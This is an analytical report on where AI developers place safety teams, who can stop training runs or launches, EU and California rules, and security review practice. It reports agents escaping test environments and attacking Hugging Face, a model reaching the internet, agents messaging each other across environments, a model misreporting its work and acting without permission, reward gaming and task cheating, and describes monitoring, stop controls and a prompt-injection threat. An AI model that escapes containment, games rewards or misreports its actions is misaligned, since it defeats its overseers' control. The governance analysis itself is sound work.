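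Much of a model's behaviour comes from its training, so the timing of safety work matters. Heidecke's responsibilities, for example, included rule-based rewards, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers against rules that staff have written. If the rules accidentally reward a model for claiming that it has finished a task when it hasn't, safety staff who work with the training team can correct the rules when the habit first appears. Staff who see the model only after training must ask for more training or add a filter that catches some of the false claims. Either option takes time, which a short release schedule may not allow.

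Safety researchers need access to training data, computing power and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Research managers usually control these. Safety staff who share a manager with the training team can ask for what they need without negotiating between departments. They are also more likely to hear about a new training method before the team has committed to it.

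Superalignment is an awkward case for this argument. The team was part of research and the chief scientist helped lead it, yet it apparently received a small fraction of the computing power that OpenAI had promised. A team outside research might have received even less. But being close to the people who allocate computing power did not secure the promised amount, and nobody seems to have had both the authority and the will to enforce the pledge.

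A researcher who understands the training code can suggest a fix when she raises an objection, so colleagues will probably take her more seriously. Glaese's promotion can be seen in the same way, because she had led alignment and was already a research executive. OpenAI therefore put its safety teams under someone with experience of safety work, which critics tend to overlook when they describe the merger simply as research taking over safety.

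Brockman extended the argument to security, saying in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Integration makes sense when the company's own agents may break out of a test environment, because the people who trained an agent, those who studied its behaviour and those who built its containment each know something the others need.

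These are good reasons for safety staff to work closely with researchers every day, but weaker reasons for the two groups to have the same boss. A company can give safety staff access to checkpoints and a place in planning meetings while someone outside research manages them. Shared management is easier to arrange and probably harder for busy colleagues to ignore, but it has drawbacks.

### The argument for separation

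The main objection to placing safety teams inside research concerns incentives. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, whose job is to produce better models. Chen is therefore responsible both for how fast models improve and for the teams that may say a model isn't ready.

Suppose an evaluator wants two more weeks to investigate a worrying result, but the research group wants to release the model on Friday. Glaese can decide the matter herself, and if the evaluator appeals, the next manager is Mark Chen. Even if both are careful, they may lean towards release because they would feel the effects of a delay immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. If they decide against the delay, the chief executive may never learn that anyone asked for it.

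A separate head of safety who reported to the chief executive could take the dispute to him on equal terms with the head of research. The conflict of interest would remain, because the chief executive also wants to release models, but the decision would go to someone who is also answerable for the company's legal position, reputation and relations with the board. But he would have to settle more disputes, often with less technical knowledge than Glaese.

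Employees can also feel pressure without an open dispute. Managers decide on their pay, promotions and projects, and employees may learn which findings their managers would rather not hear. There is no public evidence that this has happened under Glaese, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because there would be no record of concerns that employees never raised.

Constantin raises a different objection, that after the change to Preparedness no single team had a full view of the risks. Risks can combine across subjects. A model might be fairly good at finding software flaws and at working for days without help. Neither ability might be alarming when measured separately, but together they might allow the model to break into a network without a person directing it. The cyber lead and the self-improvement lead could each report acceptable results and still miss this danger.

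OpenAI has a partial answer, because all three leads report to Jain and she can compare their results. But she is also responsible for the rest of safety systems, so she may not have time to do what a full-time head of Preparedness would. Some risks may also have no obvious owner. The three subjects OpenAI named match the main categories in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. That version also listed dangers the company was still studying, such as models that undermine safeguards, and OpenAI did not say in its August statement who was responsible for those.

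Separate teams, however, are easy to close. Superalignment ended when its leaders left, AGI Readiness when Brundage left, and Mission Alignment when Achiam changed jobs. A small team with a famous leader may depend too much on that person's standing with the chief executive. A company would find it harder to remove safety staff from every research group at once. But journalists notice when a named team disappears, whereas a company could gradually reassign integrated safety staff without anyone outside finding out.

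### What OpenAI's history can show

The number of people leaving OpenAI's safety teams is weak evidence of how safe the company is unless it is compared with departures from the rest of the company and from other developers. Axios lists Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, among those who left or announced their departure in the summer of 2026. OpenAI lost experience that would have been hard to replace quickly. But senior commercial executives left in the same weeks, and one of Axios' sources described the departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, though that source may have had an interest in saying so.

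People also leave safety roles for different reasons. Leike left in protest, Lilian Weng left the top safety systems job to help found another company, and Candela moved to a different role at OpenAI. These moves shouldn't be treated as signs of the same problem. When Fortune (2024) reported on the loss of safety researchers that August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Neither the departures nor this statement shows how often the safety teams found serious problems or whether anyone fixed them.

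The timing of the reorganisations also makes comparison difficult. Superalignment lasted about ten months, and Scandinaro had led Preparedness for about six at the time of the reported break-up. The models became much more capable over the same period. If incidents increased after a reorganisation, the cause could be the new structure, the disruption of reorganising, or the new models.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to link an incident to where a safety team sits. It happened within days of the July merger, too soon for the merger to have had much effect. Safety had apparently been under the chief research officer since March, so a critic could blame that earlier move instead. But the critic would need evidence beyond the reporting line that a separate safety team would have spotted the weakness in the test environment or had the authority to stop the test.

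OpenAI's promises of resources and the names of its safety teams have been poor predictors of what those teams later had. The company has also reorganised so often that staff must have repeatedly had to relearn who was responsible for what. According to CTech, employees told the Financial Times of growing frustration and burnout, and one source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that people were not focused enough. These accounts are evidence about morale, which may affect safety work, but nobody has measured by how much.

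David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, thinks the main problem is the company's culture rather than where its safety teams sit. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he pointed especially to OpenAI's habit of moving quickly from one launch to the next and fixing problems as they appear. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Robinson's account is valuable because he saw many launches from the inside, but it is one person's judgement.

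The redundancy Robinson recommends is hard to achieve without some separation between teams, even if he is right that culture matters more than the organisation chart. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants developers to copy the "layers of redundancy" found in nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. A second check adds little if the same manager can overrule both for the same reason.

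To compare integration with separation properly, researchers would need to know how many serious problems staff found under each arrangement, how early they found them, how long the fixes took and how often a safety objection delayed a release. They would also need to compare similar models over similar periods. OpenAI has not published figures that would allow this.

### Dividing the work by task

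The arguments for integration and separation apply to different kinds of safety work. Staff who design rewards, correct unwanted behaviour during training or build safeguards into a model should probably sit inside research, because they change the model and can do this well only while others are building it.

The argument for separation is stronger for staff who judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, or whether its safeguards are good enough. They assess the work of the people who train the model, so their manager should not be someone whose main job is to make models better. At OpenAI, Heidecke's organisation did both kinds of work, so moving it as a whole would put some people in the wrong place.

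A developer that divided the work this way would have to guarantee the assessors access to the same checkpoints as the researchers, early notice of changes to training, and a computing budget that research managers could not cut by themselves. Someone outside research would also have to check that the assessors received that budget, since Superalignment's experience suggests that a public promise is not enough.

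Few specialists understand both frontier training and, say, virology, so a company that put its best ones in a separate assessment group would have fewer to help the training teams. Moving staff between the two groups every year or two could spread their knowledge, provided that nobody assessed a model they had recently helped to train. The separate group would also need one person to write a combined assessment of biology, cybersecurity, self-improvement and any risks that fall between them. A small developer might not be able to afford this, but OpenAI and its largest competitors could.

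## Who can stop a training run or a launch?

A safety team with good access and an independent manager still cannot stop a launch if it can only give advice. METR's comparison of developers' policies lists the conditions for halting development separately from the arrangements for accountability. A company can promise to stop at a certain level of danger without specifying who decides whether a model has reached it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make most of these decisions, and a board can intervene in some cases. Google DeepMind relies on review councils, whose power over executives is less clear.

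### OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI's evaluators find that a new model could help a novice make a known pathogen. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, one report covers what the model can do and another covers the proposed safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It judges how much risk would remain and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

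OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot enforce its recommendation. According to the company's *Preparedness Framework*, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates can approve or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became an independent board committee in September 2024, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, as SD Times reported in *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the for-profit company. It can halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring.

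The committee has used this authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on other occasions. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a launch, but it did not establish which models were involved or what would have happened if Altman had refused.

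Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. In September it found no public evidence that the part-time members had any dedicated staff. Kolter was the only OpenAI Foundation director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board, although the restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He probably counts as the second director, because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His knowledge should help the committee question technical claims, though it still needs someone to bring those claims to its attention.

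In late September, OpenAI proposed a stronger check on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries.

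卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the process. The documentation covers the model's alignment training, the barriers around it and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, identifying weaknesses in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond. Finally, a group of senior leaders reviews the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

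This would considerably strengthen the position of Saachi Jain, the head of safety, who could refuse to let a run continue even if her manager, Mia Glaese, wanted it to. Glaese would presumably still influence Jain's pay and prospects, and Altman could replace either of them. The guidelines also give senior leaders a personal reason to take the process seriously. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, performance reviews should hold those in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incident response.

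OpenAI had begun to implement these guidelines, which applied to training rather than launches. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that implementing them fully would be a great improvement but was not sure it would be enough.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. "May" is weaker than the earlier description, in which the SAG reviews both reports before deployment. The difference could be loose wording in a public summary, or it could mean the SAG no longer sees every case.

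OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should settle who can stop a training run or a launch, but its current text dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Without a published replacement, the Safety Advisory Group's right to advise has a clearer basis than the head of safety's right to veto.

### Anthropic

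At Anthropic, the same pathogen result would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has a formal right to decide. The evaluators could not stop the model themselves and would need to persuade that officer, reportedly Jared Kaplan, a senior research executive.

It is less clear what would happen if Kaplan refused and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to proceed. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the two made the final decision together. The officer's right of approval gives Kaplan a basis for refusing, but Amodei runs the company and could presumably appoint someone else. The board could also intervene under its ordinary authority over management.

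Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, the company's risk reports assess both a model's overall risk and its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what other companies' models already create. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

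Requiring higher-level approval makes sense here, because "Our competitors are doing it anyway" is an easy argument to make during a race and can be used to justify a model that nobody would call safe on its own. But executives can strongly influence whether the requirement applies, because they help decide which argument the company relies on. If they conclude that the overall risk is acceptable, they don't need the competitor argument or the trust's approval. The trust could still elect different directors in response, but that would be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

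Anthropic (2026) updated the policy again on 26 May. The board only has to consult the trust about such changes. The trust can therefore veto some risky decisions, but it can block changes to the rules that give it that veto only through the directors it elects.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results that show a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. Under the 2025 framework, staff who see the pathogen result would prepare a response plan. One or more corporate bodies would then review and approve the plan, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a Google council for trust and safety compliance.

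The right to approve a plan is stronger than the SAG's right to recommend one. But the words "such as" let Google choose the council, and approving a response plan may not mean approving the launch. It is unclear whether DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or Google's Sundar Pichai could overrule a council that refused. Council members are often senior managers, so a refusal might be a disagreement among executives. There is no public account of a Google council blocking a Gemini launch, so Google's rules have been tested less publicly than OpenAI's.

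### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the research environment and extended its monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

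OpenAI presented the pauses as company decisions and did not name who made them. It was most likely Altman or the research executives, because the pauses affected several teams and a lot of computing power. There is no evidence that a safety team could have forced the pauses, but the possibility that Astra had critical cyber capabilities strengthened the safety staff's case under the Preparedness Framework.

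The framework was little help in deciding when to resume. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had meant to specify safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Astra reached it. Leadership therefore had to judge what protection was enough while the largest run was paused. It is not known whether the SSC approved the restart.

On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The responders may have lacked the authority to stop the work, but their advice suggests that they didn't think stopping was necessary, and a formal veto would have helped only if the person holding it had seen the danger.

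OpenAI's new monitoring rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. For the most serious alerts, the company pages its safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is unclear what happens if the research team declares a false alarm and the security team disagrees.

The next serious case came on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

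A responder might reasonably stop one model that has escaped its limits. Halting all the leading runs for 11 days puts a company behind its competitors, so that decision probably needed approval from senior executives. OpenAI did not identify them, and there is no evidence that safety staff could have insisted on the longer pause. The company published its proposal for individual vetoes about a week after the breach, while the pause was still in force.

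OpenAI has also made it easier to carry out an order to stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service called Control Room, which gives every research job an identity. The software running the model must get permission from the service before producing output. If someone stops a job, the service denies permission and the model stops within 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also issue the stop command. If Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot run until it recovers.

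A monitor can therefore stop a training run without anyone's agreement, but only for behaviour it can detect, and people still decide what to do next. Agentic jobs need an approved safety case, so the power to approve one may matter more than the power to stop a run. A training team that can quickly get a revised case approved could treat a stop as a short interruption.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

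OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Jain said this was because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and because it sometimes went ahead with a task without permission, using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

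Researchers had raised the problems during internal testing, so their findings influenced the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't show that she made it. The published rules would have let leadership accept or reject a safety recommendation. The SSC could have blocked the release, but there is no evidence that it needed to.

This was also an easy case, because safety staff and commercial managers could both favour cancelling the model, for different reasons. Altman described the cancellation as a normal product decision, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers already had a recent model, and the company hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. A better test of a safety team's authority would be whether it could hold back a model that customers wanted and that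 would make money.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer commit to pausing when it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Under the company's usual procedure for revising the policy, Amodei and Kaplan would have proposed the change and the board would have approved it. Safety staff could have argued against it, but they had no vote, and the trust's formal role was advisory. A commitment that protects a safety team's position is less secure if executives can propose removing it and the team cannot block the change.

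The old pledge also left room for judgement. If a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not introduce at once, the 2025 policy allowed it to use interim measures to reduce the risk until the safeguards were ready. Executives would have had to judge whether those measures were enough. The February change still matters because employees can no longer cite an unconditional promise when they ask for a pause.

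Anthropic delayed by six weeks the pretraining of new advanced models, which is the first and longest stage of training. The company said the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay shows that executives remain willing to pause in some circumstances, but it is unclear who made the decision or whether a safety team had asked for it.

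### The EU Code of Practice

European and Californian law both deal with who is responsible inside a developer. Neither gives safety staff a right to stop a model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's eighth safety and security commitment is to allocate responsibility for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

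Signatories must define four responsibilities. A board committee or an independent council normally oversees how the company handles systemic risk. An executive, such as the head of research or product, is responsible for managing that risk. Another executive supports and monitors that work, and an audit function or outside assessor checks whether it is adequate. This closely resembles the three lines model.

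In the Code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. Glaese and Kaplan both combine research with responsibility for safety, so neither fits that role. Combining the two does not prove a breach, because a company can meet the commitment in other ways or give the role to someone else, such as a compliance executive. But the Code seems to treat the conflict of interest as serious enough to guard against.

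Signatories to the Code must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include protecting staff from retaliation, surveying them anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns, and checking that the company acts on internal reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet these duties and California's, assigns European oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The board might be able to keep a model off the European market but would probably find it much harder to stop a training run in the United States.

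### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, describe their "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, and follow what they have published. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies have considerable freedom in how they describe those practices. OpenAI says it has governance structures designed to meet the law and names the legal entity responsible for compliance. For details of who approves a deployment, it refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, which it is rewriting. A regulator could identify the company responsible for a breach more easily than the executive who should have prevented it.

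The governance framework also concentrates on models released to customers, though it covers some internal use where a model might evade human oversight. Not For Private Gain criticises it for lacking the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities. OpenAI says in the governance framework that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements. California can therefore probably enforce OpenAI's promises about launches more easily than its promises about training.

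Vague company rules about who can stop a training run or a launch are a legal problem as well as a management one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable. A framework that does not identify who makes the decision is poorly suited to that purpose.

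SB 53 gives some employees a way to report dangers without going through their managers. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must not share the report with that person.

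But a covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator would qualify, but a product engineer who discovered a problem by accident might not, and contractors generally would not. Other Californian employment law protects staff who report suspected lawbreaking, but it may not protect those who report a dangerous decision that is legal.

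### Where an employee's concern can stall

Suppose a junior engineer at OpenAI notices that agents in separate test environments are leaving messages for one another. If she doesn't realise what this means, the concern may go no further. Not For Private Gain recounts that this happened in May 2026, when a team saw agents using an improvised message board but did not understand its significance.

If she does report it, her manager may treat it as a technical fault. OpenAI's governance framework lists employee escalation as one way to detect a safety incident, and an internal response plan explains how to judge its severity and whom to notify. The June advice to continue the evaluation shows that a report can reach the responders and go no further. The responders may also be under pressure to keep research moving, although there is no evidence that this influenced them in June.

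The engineer then has to reach someone who can overrule them. The dissent report could help if its author talks to her or reads the incident record. Otherwise, she would have to contact Jain or a member of the SAG herself, which a new employee may find intimidating. The SAG could recommend a pause, but leadership could reject it. Under the September guidelines, Jain could veto the run, so the engineer would need to convince only one senior reviewer.

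The SSC could still intervene, but its part-time directors depend heavily on what the company tells them. It is not known whether, before the Hugging Face attack, anyone had told them about the earlier escapes. The guidelines would let the committee read safety cases and give auditors enough access to check the claims in them. That would help only if the safety case included the engineer's concern, or if a director knew to ask about it.

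At Anthropic, an employee could anonymously report a possible breach of the scaling policy. The board receives quarterly updates on such reports, which may reveal a pattern of ignored complaints, but a training run can finish before then. The employee would also have to present the concern as a breach of the policy, which may be hard if the danger is new and was not foreseen when the policy was written.

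Employees can also raise concerns with outside assessors. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. An engineer who has already failed to persuade her managers may be reluctant to let the company know she is talking to outsiders.

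She could go to the attorney general, and the company cannot forbid this if she is a covered employee. By then she would need reasonable grounds to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. A junior engineer who has seen a few odd messages, but not the logs from the other test environments, may not have those grounds.

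## How do safety and security staff work with product teams?

Product engineers settle most problems with a new product by working with a safety or security specialist during development, without involving an executive. The speed and quality of that work depend partly on which team the specialist belongs to. A company can have a central team that reviews everything, embed specialists in its product teams, or train security champions to support a central team. Most of the evidence about these arrangements comes from ordinary software security, which has a much longer record than AI safety.

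### Central teams, embedded specialists and champions

Suppose a product team wants its chat assistant to read a customer's email and send replies. Under central review, the team describes the feature on a form and joins a queue. A reviewer reads the design, asks questions and lists what the team must change, then checks the changes before release. The same few people see every product, so they can apply consistent standards and may notice when two teams make the same mistake.

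Waiting for reviews slows product teams down. If ten reviewers each finish two reviews a week and product teams submit 22, the backlog grows by two a week. After six months, the backlog is 52 reviews, and a new request waits more than two and a half weeks before a reviewer starts on it. Even a team with enough reviewers for an average week will fall behind if several products are due to launch in the same month.

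Anthropic had this bottleneck before its April freeze on changes to training tasks, because a person had to judge every task that the automated monitors flagged. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and required staff to re-certify each repaired task before it returned to training. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. Reviewers with long queues have an obvious reason to dismiss doubtful flags quickly, though Anthropic did not blame overwork.

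A specialist embedded in the product team hears about a new email feature at the first planning meeting and can object to a risky design the same afternoon, so the team rarely has to wait for her. Working closely with other teams also helps safety staff. When Anthropic set up its Safeguards Research Team, it expected that working with the operational Safeguards organisation would quickly show the researchers whether their solutions worked.

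When embedding fails, it is usually because the specialist loses her independence. Her closest colleagues want to launch, and a product manager may assign her work and judge her performance. After a year, she may have helped design much of what she is supposed to criticise. Continuing to report to the central security team gives her some protection, but she still works beside the people whose launch she delays. Embedding also requires a lot of staff, because a specialist who belongs to one team cannot easily help another.

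Under the third arrangement, the central team trains an engineer in the product team as a champion. The champion answers routine questions, runs the standard checks and passes hard cases to the specialists, so only those cases wait in the queue. In the email example, the champion could confirm that the feature encrypts stored messages, but would ask for help with the possibility that the assistant would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

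Champions vary in skill, and a weak one may not recognise a hard case. They also have another job, so they tend to put off security work when the product is late. Because they report to the product team's manager, they are a poor choice to decide whether the product is safe enough to release.

Companies can mix these arrangements. *Exploring the Shift*, an article for software managers and security professionals, notes that the specialist group may have some members at headquarters and others in engineering. For example, a developer could embed specialists in the teams that handle model weights and rely on champions for its billing pages.

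### How many specialists and champions?

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a recurring survey of companies' software security programmes. Assessors interview each company and record which of a standard list of activities it carries out. The survey began with nine companies in 2008. Its latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 companies with 223,700 developers, according to Black Duck (2026), the software security company that runs it.

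Black Duck's announcement of that edition does not give the number of security staff, so a staffing estimate has to use older figures. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counted about 3,600 software security specialists and 7,500 champions for about 270,000 developers at 130 companies, or one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. In 2019 the average was one specialist for every 73 developers, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). The two specialist ratios show no sign of a large change, though they may be averaged differently.

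As an illustration, consider an AI developer with 2,000 engineers:

| | Ratio in BSIMM14 | Number for 2,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 3,600 ÷ 270,000 = 1.33% | about 27 |
| Champions | 7,500 ÷ 270,000 = 2.78% | about 56 |

If the engineers work in teams of eight, there are 250 teams, or about nine for each specialist, so the company could not embed a specialist in every team. Even the 56 champions would reach fewer than one team in four. If each champion spent half a day a week on security, their combined time would equal that of fewer than six full-time staff.

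The champion figure is probably too low for a company that has champions, because it includes the 50 of the 130 companies that had none. The other 80 averaged 93 champions each, but a few large programmes raised that average, and the median was 40. The specialist ratio also varies. Among the companies that carried out the fewest security activities, specialists averaged 3.8% of the number of developers, which would mean 76 people at the illustrative company. The ratio may be high there because many of those companies are small, and even a small company needs a few specialists to have a programme.

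These ratios describe current practice and don't establish how many specialists companies need. They also leave out people who study a model's behaviour, so an AI developer would need safety staff as well. Black Duck finds that AI-assisted development is speeding up the production of code, so the number of engineers may predict the specialists' review workload less well than it used to.

Companies with champions scored 25% higher on average in BSIMM14, but this is weak evidence that champions make software safer. The score counts security activities, and three of the 126 activities concern champions themselves, so a company gets some credit simply for having them. Older programmes also tend to have both higher scores and more champions, and Black Duck acknowledges that it cannot tell which is the cause. The survey does not count the break-ins that champions prevented. Ciaran Martin, who founded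 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that cybersecurity as a whole has plenty of data, but that measures of what works are very hard to find.

Training may explain some of the variation in champions' skill. All nine companies in the 2008 survey gave staff basic security training, but only 51.2% of companies did so in BSIMM15, according to Black Duck (2025). The latest edition records a partial recovery, a move from multi-day courses to short lessons during ordinary work, and a 29% rise in companies whose specialists answer questions in open discussion channels. Short lessons are more useful to engineers who know what to ask than to champions who have to notice unfamiliar dangers.

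### A launch under a security development lifecycle

A security development lifecycle builds security work into every stage of making a product. Microsoft introduced its version in 2004. Around that time, many companies didn't test for security flaws until just before release, when fixing them was expensive and likely to delay the launch. They gradually moved the tests earlier, and later began to check designs before writing any code.

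For the email assistant, the work starts with a threat model, which lists what the company must protect, who might attack it and how. The product team and its champion would probably write the first draft, and a specialist would add attacks they had missed. One entry might describe a stranger who sends the customer an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward any password-reset messages it finds.

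At the design review, a specialist looks for ways to make that attack impossible or less harmful. She might ask the team to let the assistant draft replies but require the customer to press "send". The change is easy to make at this point, but after launch it would annoy customers who had got used to automatic replies. Many companies skip this step. In the BSIMM15 scorecard from Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, only 46% of 121 companies reviewed the design of their high-risk applications, while 86% hired outside penetration testers.

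Next, automated tools scan the code for known kinds of flaws, and human testers try the attacks in the threat model and any others they can think of. The testers should not have to repair what they find. Microsoft's AI Red Team, for example, leaves the fixes to product and platform-security teams.

The testers or the central team then rank each finding by how much damage it could do and how easily someone could exploit it. Suppose they find three problems with the email assistant:

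- An email can still make the assistant forward messages without the customer's approval. This is critical, and the team must fix it before launch.
- A log keeps the text of emails for longer than the company's privacy policy allows. This is a medium finding, and the team has 60 days.
- An error message reveals which version of a program the company uses. This is a low finding, and the team can fix it in the next planned update.

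The deadlines here are examples, but a company should set its own before it knows which findings they will affect, because a team about to launch will easily persuade itself that a critical finding is a medium one. Each finding also needs a named person who must fix it, and someone outside the team should hear about any that are overdue. Otherwise the low and medium findings tend to stay unfixed from one release to the next.

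The team cannot correct the log by launch day, so the risk owner signs a risk acceptance, which states what remains wrong, why the company can tolerate it for now and when the acceptance expires. The product executive who will answer for any harm should sign it. If the security reviewer signs instead, she takes responsibility for a risk that she has no budget or staff to reduce. Whether she can block the launch is a separate question.

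In the BSIMM15 scorecard, 90% of companies had security checkpoints, but only 57% required someone to sign off on security before release. At least 40 of the 121 companies therefore had a checkpoint but didn't require sign-off. Such a checkpoint can still catch flaws, but if something goes wrong later, it may be hard to tell whether anyone knowingly accepted the risk or everyone assumed someone else had.

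After release, staff watch for attacks, take reports from outside researchers and use what they learn in the next threat model. If a customer reports that the assistant followed instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, the team should fix that flaw and then check whether the same attack works through any other kind of document the assistant can read.

### What changes for an AI model

Microsoft (2026) has expanded its lifecycle to cover risks specific to AI, and says that the new version "goes far beyond a checklist".

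Three features of AI models make the ordinary steps harder to follow.

Further training adjusts the whole model, so a behaviour that testers ruled out in one version may appear in the next. The Frontier Model Forum recommends security reviews before deployment, after significant changes and periodically after that. A model in training may change significantly every few days.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had picked up the habit from tasks that did mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks.

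That repair was possible because staff caught the problem early. By contrast, Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on tasks until late in training. Engineers can't fix a model by correcting a faulty line, but they can retrain it, filter its answers, restrict what it can do or accept the risk. None of these is certain to remove the behaviour, so nobody may know how to meet a 60-day deadline for a repair. A developer can instead set a deadline for a temporary safeguard and make the signed acceptance of the risk expire when the next version of the model is ready.

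Even deciding whether a finding is closed can be difficult, because many failures occur only some of the time. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in every 1,000 attempts. If testers see no failures in *n* independent attempts, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need 3,000 clean attempts to conclude that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000, and would have to repeat the test for each new version. The result would also be weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who searches for the rare wording that works. Westerhoff accordingly describes the work at Microsoft as raising the cost of an attack, a more modest aim than making attacks impossible.

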